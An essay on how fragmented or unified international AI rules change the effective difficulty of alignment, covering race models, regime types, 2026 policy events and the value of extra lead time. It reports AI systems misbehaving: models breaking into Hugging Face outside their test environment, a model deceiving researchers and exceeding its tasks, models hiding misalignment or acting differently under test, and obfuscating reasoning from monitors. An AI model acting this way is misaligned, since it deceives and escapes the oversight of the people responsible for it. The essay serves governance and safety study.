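# How fragmented or unified international rules would change the difficulty of AI alignment

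## How could international rules change a technical problem?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching it. Researchers work on this technical problem by changing how they train, test and monitor AI models. Meanwhile, governments are writing AI rules that differ from country to country. Whether those differences make alignment harder depends on which parts of the researchers' work the rules can affect.

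In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the models acted on their own and outside their test environment. They used their hacking skills where OpenAI had not meant them to. Alignment research tries to close this gap between what a system can do and what people want it to do.

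The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, explains that the mathematical target used in training captures only part of what developers want. For example, a company may train a model to predict the next word in a text when it wants a product that gives accurate, useful information. In one study the report describes, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. This training also made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did.

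### Intrinsic and effective difficulty

Alignment is difficult in two senses. Its intrinsic difficulty is how hard the scientific problem is, regardless of who works on it or how long they have. Its effective difficulty is how hard it is to align every dangerous system in time, given how many developers there are and how much time, information and security they have. Similarly, the chemistry of a cure is the same whether one laboratory or fifty look for it, but the odds of having the cure before an epidemic depend a good deal on how the laboratories are organised.

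International rules cannot change how neural networks, the layered mathematical structures behind current AI, generalise from their training data. If a method for making models honest fails on unfamiliar inputs, it will fail under any country's rules. Nor can rules by themselves produce scientific discoveries, and Bengio and colleagues describe large gaps in the science: researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and nobody can yet give robust, numerical assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A sceptic could conclude that only this intrinsic difficulty matters, but rules can change five things around the science.

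Most obviously, international rules could change how much time developers have to work on alignment. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure between countries, particularly where one government believes others are not taking comparable measures. A limit that binds all the rivals removes the disadvantage of waiting, but a limit that binds only one of them may increase it.

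Rules also govern what information developers share. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during training and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can seldom reproduce the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Two companies may therefore run into the same failure without either knowing about the other. Regulators can also find out late. According to 高, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI law, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

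Security matters because other people can remove a model's alignment. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run and modify the model, and researchers have shown that simple modifications can bypass the safeguards of even advanced models. A developer may therefore align a system well and still face a misaligned copy of it. Rules can require protection against theft and determine who may publish weights.

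The chance that every dangerous system is aligned depends partly on how many developers must succeed. Suppose that each developer has a probability *p* of aligning its system, and that their successes are independent. The chance that all *n* succeed is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 90%, the chance of safety is 90% with one developer, 59% with five and 35% with ten. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models process information in similar ways. If all developers used the same method and it worked for all or for none, ten would be no riskier than one. Real cases lie between these extremes, so the number of developers still matters, but the formula understates the chance that all succeed.

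Fifth, rules can affect which systems get built, and this is the closest they come to changing the intrinsic problem. Some designs are easier to check than others. Methods exist for verifying a model's safety properties, but models built with them rarely perform as well as ordinary ones, so a company facing competition has little reason to use them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data can also keep a model from learning how to make biological weapons. A rule requiring such choices would change which network researchers have to align, though not how neural networks behave in general.

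None of this guarantees that rules help. Some regimes decide which models need extra care by the amount of computing power used in training, but developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers questions instead. Such a threshold may miss the models that matter while taking up the time of people who could be studying them. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to assess in detail how the rules already in force have affected actual risk. The case that rules change effective difficulty therefore rests on individually plausible mechanisms, with little measured evidence.

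### How hard is the problem to begin with?

How much those mechanisms matter depends on the intrinsic difficulty of alignment, which experts dispute. AI governance researchers Martin, Bullock and Katzke set out the possibilities on a ten-level scale. It sorts possible worlds by the kind of technique that would be enough to align transformative AI (roughly, systems able to automate much of the economy).

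In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Interpretability probes examine a model's internal computations for signs of things such as deception. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising work that is too difficult for people to check unaided. The right-hand column below draws on the *International AI Safety Report*.

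| Level | What would be enough | Where matters stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Current techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback | In wide use, though too much training for approval can make models flatter or deceive |
| 4–7 | Experimental techniques, such as interpretability probes and scalable oversight | Monitors of internal computation can detect deception, but not yet reliably |
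| 8–10 | Fundamentally new approaches, or nothing at all | Researchers would have to find the approach first |

At the easy end of the scale, alignment happens almost by default, because current techniques keep working on systems far more capable than humans and a drive to gain power never arises by accident. At the hard end, any system trained by deep learning develops such a drive once it becomes capable enough, whatever its makers do.

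Rules make the least difference to alignment at these two extremes. If ordinary training is sufficient, a hurried developer in a lightly regulated country will align its systems about as well as a careful one elsewhere, since the method costs little and the developer wants a product that follows instructions. An international agreement might still be worth having, for instance to prevent deliberate misuse, but alignment would not depend on it. If nothing works, even ten more years and perfect sharing of test results would not produce an aligned system. Only the last of the five mechanisms would help then, because a rule can stop people from building the system even if the alignment problem remains unsolved. That is why the three researchers turn to a moratorium when alignment is very hard.

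Between the extremes of difficulty, a solution exists or can be found, but someone has to find it, pay for it and apply it everywhere in time. Probes that work in one laboratory are of little use if its rivals don't know about them or would fall too far behind by using them. The lower part of the top band arguably belongs here too. At level 8, a long search might find the missing approach, and extra time would then be more valuable than at any other level.

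Nobody knows which level is the true one. The scale organises expert judgement, and its numbers are not measurements. The failures described above are only weak evidence against the view that today's practice is adequate, because the warmth study concerned a side effect in chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use. For alignment's sake, readers have reason to care how countries divide up their rules unless they are confident that the true level is 1 or 10.

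### Three kinds of regime

Under unified rules, one agreement binds all countries able to build the most advanced AI and lets them check each other's compliance. Under partial coordination, some countries share tests, standards or reporting, but no binding limits apply to all of them. Under fragmented rules, national or regional regimes differ, compete or conflict, and no binding agreement connects the leading AI powers.

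Much of the argument for unified rules is about gaps between countries' rules. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which covers markets where many AI agents trade and work together, calls for harmonised regulation so that misaligned agents have no safe haven, and adds that compliance may need verification. Agents can easily operate across borders, so the weakest rules may become the standard for everyone. Unified rules could cover most AI development with only a few signatories. According to Bengio and colleagues, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. "Notable" is a broader category than "most advanced", so development of the most advanced models may well be even more concentrated.

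*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere. It says that shared evaluations, technical standards and incident reporting can ease the fear of losing ground to faster rivals, provided that the sharing includes the developers and activities that pose the hazard. Sharing among careful countries would do little about a reckless country that did not take part.

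*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala for the United Nations University, describes how partial coordination could work in practice. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes that countries recognise each other's safety certificates, much as standard shipping containers let ports handle each other's cargo. Alignment is harder to certify than the size of a container, because no accepted measurement establishes that a model is aligned and some models behave differently when they are being tested. Countries that recognised each other's certificates today might therefore only be passing on each other's mistakes.

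Marwala warns that under fragmented rules, developers who find safety audits too burdensome in one country will move to another, until avoiding the rules becomes a competitive advantage. This is a prediction, and he gives no example of an AI developer that has moved for this reason. He also expects a patchwork of rules to favour large companies, which can afford lawyers for every jurisdiction. Fewer developers would then have to succeed at alignment, but more of the world would depend on each one's methods, so a single undetected fault would spread further.

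Real regimes mix the three, usually by subject. Countries may have fragmented rules on deployment (who may sell which system and on what terms) and still share their testing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) records that the United States helped to set up an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose work includes joint tests of the most capable models. The members' laws on AI nevertheless have little in common. It therefore makes more sense to ask how unified the rules are on each subject than to give the whole world one label.

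### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Makers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of losing human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The evaluation unit is small for these powers, with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, attributes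 part of the delay to missing technical standards.

The United States relies on export controls and on voluntary tools such as its standards institute's risk management framework. California has gone further with a transparency law, SB 53. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new federal curbs on AI chips were straining relations with China in November.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe China's binding measures on generative AI services and on labelling AI-made content. The country's broader AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance.

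The United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

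On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact", a proposed agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

### What coordination gains and costs

Rules are fragmented between the United States and China, with only a little coordination on incidents. Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubts that binding rules will follow soon, because the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses and so gains little from a treaty, while China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Its analysts think a lasting system may come only after a crisis. The policy writer Anton Leicht reaches a similar view in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He adds that governments keep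 changing their minds about how important AI is, so a bargain struck this year may look wrong to its signatories before they ratify it. He expects narrow agreements made in reaction to events.

Bengio, by contrast, argues in remarks quoted in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* that an agreement is now in every country's rational interest, as happened with nuclear risks. The two positions are compatible, because Chatham House and Leicht describe how governments currently see their interests, while Bengio describes what he thinks those interests are. So far, the meetings of 2026 fit the sceptics' forecast better, since neither produced a commitment requiring one side to open its models to the other.

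The *International AI Safety Report* gives arguments for and against more international coordination. It says that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harms that cross borders, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, and governments' uneven ability to regulate. Incompatible national standards can also split markets or make safety measures less effective. The report's arguments against coordination are that it limits national sovereignty, can mean long negotiations between countries with different values, leaves governments less room to fit rules to their own circumstances, and reduces experiments in regulation.

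Bengio and colleagues put no numbers on either side and recommend no policy. For alignment, the loss of experiments deserves more weight than it usually gets. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably expose a misaligned model. Countries under different regimes can try several kinds, while a single treaty might lock in a poor one for years. Slow negotiation is also a problem when the best models improve from month to month. Both problems arise mainly with binding, uniform limits. Countries that pool their test results give up much less and can still disagree about how to act on the results.

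## Do fragmented rules make developers move faster and spend less on alignment?

The alignment tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to align a system. Under fragmented rules, a developer that accepts this tax may lose to a foreign rival that doesn't. The feared result is an all-out race, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says would leave less time to work on alignment, divert resources from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

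Most of the evidence for this prediction comes from mathematical models. Their makers assume what each competitor wants, then calculate how it would behave.

### A race between two developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

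A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Alternatively, it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then has the higher score and wins, with an average payoff of almost *s* − Δ. The follower accepts defeat as long as

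*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/*e*. If it is more careful than that, the follower will overtake it by being less careful. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Most safety the leader can afford (Δ/*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

An agreement can reduce the risk by lowering enmity (*e*). Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. An agreement can also protect the leader's lead (Δ), for instance by making it harder for the follower to steal the leader's work. With enmity at 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would let the leader choose total safety.

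Governments can also require a minimum level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if such a law binds only one team, but the payoffs in their model are enough to calculate it. The table below keeps the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 0.4.

| Legal minimum for safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6, for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |
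| 0.8, for the leader only | Follower | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| 0.6, for both | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

A moderate law in the leader's country makes the world less safe here, because the follower wins with fewer precautions than the leader would have taken without the law. A stricter law reduces the risk, because it slows the leader so much that the follower can win while being fairly careful, but few governments would want to lose the race this way. A common minimum of 0.6 works much better, because the follower cannot go below it and the leader can therefore raise its own safety to 0.8 and still win. Compared with no law, the leader's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.48.

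The number of competitors also affects the risk. If enmity is 1 and teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average risk under full information is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, these figures fall to 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be dangerous. That would be a problem for international agreements, which usually depend on each side knowing what the other is doing.

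### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

In the model above, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states take more care.

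The effect of sharing information depends on how decisive the race is. Two states that see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. At that threshold, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

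Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. But the public launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and set off the space race. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

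Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason to favour openness. They study two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding to go slowly. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves this out because its teams choose only once. Real developers choose repeatedly over years, so the case for openness is stronger than that model suggests.

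*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds an exception to the formula Δ/*e*, which implies that a larger lead is always safer. In their model, states learn about a technology over time and can wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or is very far behind, doesn't gamble on a risky version. A hostile laggard that is close enough to have a chance may cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but could still win by leaving the track.

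Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played companies in a race, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. In the two-company game, as described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Because that risk falls only on the company that takes it, the experiment shows how competition affects people's willingness to gamble with their own winnings, but not what they would do if a mistake could harm everyone.

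The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips partly to preserve its lead. If these export controls leave Chinese developers far behind, the models suggest there will be less pressure to cut back on safety. If the controls leave them close behind but frustrated, they could encourage the risk-taking that Stafford and colleagues describe, especially if the controls also increase enmity. Nobody yet knows which case applies. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, considers an alternative in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing under some conditions, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

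### When better safety technology increases the risk

Developers may respond to a safer technology by taking more chances with it, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation. It could result from sharing safety research, which looks like the easiest form of international cooperation because it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

In an example Stafford and colleagues calculate with enmity of 0.3, a state can deploy either the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build or a weaker version that carries a 5% risk of disaster each time.

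- If the powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states avoid it. They deploy only the weaker version, and only once the laggard has caught up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back while it is behind.
- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% therefore makes each use of it safer but leads both states to start using it, so the total risk can rise. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it, any further improvement reduces the total risk. Hostile states reach that point sooner because they are willing to use more dangerous versions.

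This is only a possibility in a model, and it doesn't show that alignment research is harmful. It does suggest that countries should be careful about sharing safety methods without also limiting deployment. A binding limit would stop developers from trading all of the added safety for more speed or power.

Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a government subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for one developer. Subsidizing a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. A government that backs its national champion because it seems a little more responsible than foreign competitors could therefore make matters worse.

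### How much faster is a race?

The models so far show the direction of the effect but give no timelines. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate its size. In its model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research into more capable models. The model covers the "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they may put into capability research.

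Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that competing companies would choose that speed. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on assumptions about danger and competition that nobody has measured. The comparison suggests that companies race partly because each bears only a share of the risk it creates, and partly because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% or 44% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and following a common rule, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. An agreement to share the prize would therefore remove much of the pressure to race, much as lowering *e* does in the simpler model.

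In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow only partway. By the same reasoning, a national law would do least where the strongest competitors are abroad. Gan also finds that devoting a larger share of computing power to safety is a poor substitute for slowing down. Even if every company had to raise that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would stay far higher than under the common rule.

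The number of competing companies also affects how much they invest in safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which firms shift resources from safety to speed when more of them share the pool. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average. A country that promotes several AI companies to keep its domestic market competitive may therefore weaken their incentive to invest in alignment. Having many competing firms is a different kind of fragmentation from having different national laws, but the effects of the two can add up.

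### Can rivals hold back without a treaty?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) accepts it for AI development if the payoffs meet certain conditions, but also points to an alternative from the study of arms races, the stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects others to be restrained. Which game applies depends largely on how dangerous the competitors think racing is.

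In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either firm, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Even a weak agreement could help in this middle range, because each firm already wants to slow down and only needs to believe that its rival will too.

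*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In that model, the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter either side, because each would suffer the same harm whoever caused it. Their decisions depend mainly on the fear of being second. The disagreement is partly about whether one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Waiting gains the leader little if the rival will soon build the same system anyway, but it protects both sides if it delays when anyone reaches that level of capability.

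These models usually treat safety as a single quantity that developers trade against speed, but some alignment work improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so the alignment tax on that work may be negative. The 2013 model also assumes that any team can reach total safety by slowing down enough, which would be false at the hard end of the ten-level scale.

The models also mostly treat each company or country as one decision-maker with known aims, but governments can restrain their companies, and employees may refuse to go along with a decision. The models are good for showing how one-sided rules can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how large Δ or *e* is between the United States and China.

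### Competition and the design of AI systems

Competition may also affect what kind of system developers build. Many current models work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought. A person or a monitoring program can read it and may notice, for example, a plan to cheat on a test.

A developer could instead let a model pass its intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers, without turning them into words. Researchers sometimes call this "neuralese". It could be more efficient, because one choice among 100,000 word fragments conveys at most 17 bits, while a list of thousands of numbers can hold far more. Whether this would produce much better models in practice is uncertain. If it did, keeping the reasoning readable would mean giving up some performance, which is called an alignment tax, and the first developer to abandon readable reasoning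 would put pressure on the rest to do the same.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its Frontier Risk Report whether they used designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable. All four said they did not, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR. So far, competition does not seem to have pushed these companies into using such designs. They may be avoiding them out of concern for safety, or because the designs do not yet work well enough to be worth using.

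The evidence has two weaknesses. METR had to rely on written answers that the companies' lawyers and communications staff had looked at, and none of the four companies is Chinese, so the answers cover only one side of the international race.

Reasoning in words can also become less informative if a developer trains a model to make its reasoning look good. The model may learn to write harmless-looking text while still doing what the developer wanted to prevent. Planned Obsolescence notes that many companies have said they intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on chains of thought, but that several have done some of this training by accident. Hurried developers might make such mistakes more often. An international rule in favour of readable reasoning would therefore need to cover how companies train their models as well as which designs they use.

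### The race account and the events of 2026

The United States showed in June that a government can slow a developer without a treaty. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, describes an executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

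This weakens the claim that competition with China makes any national restraint impossible. But the withdrawal affected only one company while its rivals could continue, which is the kind of one-sided rule that is risky in the models. The 19-day interruption was too short to show whether the rivals became less careful.

In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

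This is the clearest case of restraint without a treaty, since the company gave up a planned release. It is weaker evidence that companies will accept a high alignment tax. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons not to release it. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell. A harder case would be a model that customers would love but that had failed a test for some distant danger.

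OpenAI says it also made a larger sacrifice. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in a 30 November essay that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If this is accurate, a leading company did slow down on its own. But the competitive loss it describes is also what the race account predicts, and it helps explain why OpenAI wants others to accept limits too.

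Other company leaders had already made similar appeals. Fudenberg and Koh record that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies from competition, which is a reasonable objection because a limit designed by today's leaders could also keep newcomers out.

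On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster. The audits could lower the risk, though, by making companies take more care. The leaders' support for pacing had not yet led to a commitment to slow down.

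OpenAI's proposal in November addressed the problem more directly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training, and a lower score means better predictions. Companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman's essay a week later supported the same approach, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

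In the 2013 model's terms, this would be a common safety minimum that rises with capability. The company asks its rivals to accept the same limits because it doesn't expect to hold back indefinitely by itself, which partly supports the race account. The proposal also shows that competitors can look for a way out of the race before any government requires them to.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each company tests its models on its own private code, so scores can't be compared between companies. He also objected that the measure doesn't account for what happens after initial training. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can make the model much more capable while barely changing its perplexity. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which score almost the same on text prediction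 but 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's own capability index.

Kaplan argues that if companies agreed to limit only the initial training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Models trained heavily for reward may learn to satisfy the measure of success instead of the developer's intention, so alignment could become harder even if every company kept to the agreement. A shared limit has to cover all the main ways of making a model more capable, or companies will compete on the ones it leaves out.

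Rivals also need some way to check each other. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without such evaluators, each developer would have to trust its competitors' reports about tests on code it cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress suggests that this trust would be hard to maintain, and it would be even harder between American and Chinese companies.

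## How much easier does alignment become with more time?

An international agreement that slowed the race would give developers more time to work on alignment. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much that time might help. He describes five plans, each for a different level of political will to deal with misalignment. More political will means more lead time, the period a developer can spend on safety before a less careful competitor catches up.

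| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | No assured lead |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover (misaligned AI systems permanently taking control from people) at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgements rather than experimental results.

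The two plans also differ in more than time. Under Plan A, governments care enough about misalignment to sign a demanding agreement, and developers invest heavily in safety for the whole decade. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is trying to prevent misalignment. A company with no interest in the problem could spend ten extra years just making its products more capable. The gap of 68 percentage points is therefore the combined effect of time, money and care, and time alone probably accounts for only part of it.

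Greenblatt concludes that people worried about misalignment should mostly work on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest. The value of working on a plan depends on how likely the world is to follow it, as well as on how safe it is.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the best-known description of a world with plenty of time. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. He thinks that even if it does happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

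That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for Plan A, although Greenblatt contributed to AI 2040. Kokotajlo may be counting more kinds of catastrophe, but a difference this large between collaborators is still a reason to treat both numbers as rough.

### What researchers would do with the time

Hiring more people cannot speed up research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Suppose a team wants a test that detects hidden goals in a model. It trains a model to have a hidden goal, runs the test, improves the test based on the result, and repeats the process. If each round takes three weeks, six months allows about eight rounds and ten years about 170. The lead in Plan C allows between 2 and 13 rounds, and the lead in Plan B between 17 and 52.

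Other teams can try other ideas at the same time, but nobody can begin the ninth round before knowing the result of the eighth. Three weeks per round is an assumption. If a round took one week, these numbers would triple, and a decade would still allow 20 times as many rounds as six months.

Extra rounds help only if researchers learn something from them. Kokotajlo thinks a few months are too short mainly because a very capable AI system might be misaligned, realise it and hide it until it no longer needs to. Its developers would then have no quick and reliable way to see their mistakes. Even ten years of testing would achieve little if the system could recognise and pass the tests, so extra time is most useful once researchers have some way to tell success from failure.

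Researchers also need time to study each generation of models before their company builds the next. A method that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor or on one with a different design. If AI systems take over AI research, they could go from matching human experts to far surpassing them in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Researchers would then have only weeks to learn how each new generation behaves.

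Kokotajlo expects that developers would have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Four six-month halts, for example, would add two years. He also expects part of the alignment tax to be time, because some safety measures would lengthen training. If he is right, nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, however good their methods are.

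Finally, people need time to check research that AI systems have written. Imagine that a company's AI systems write 500 safety reports a month and its staff can properly check 50. After six months, the staff have checked 300 of 3,000 reports and would need another four and a half years to check the rest. They could check a sample instead, but a misaligned system might put errors only in the few reports that matter most.

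### Can AI labour replace calendar time?

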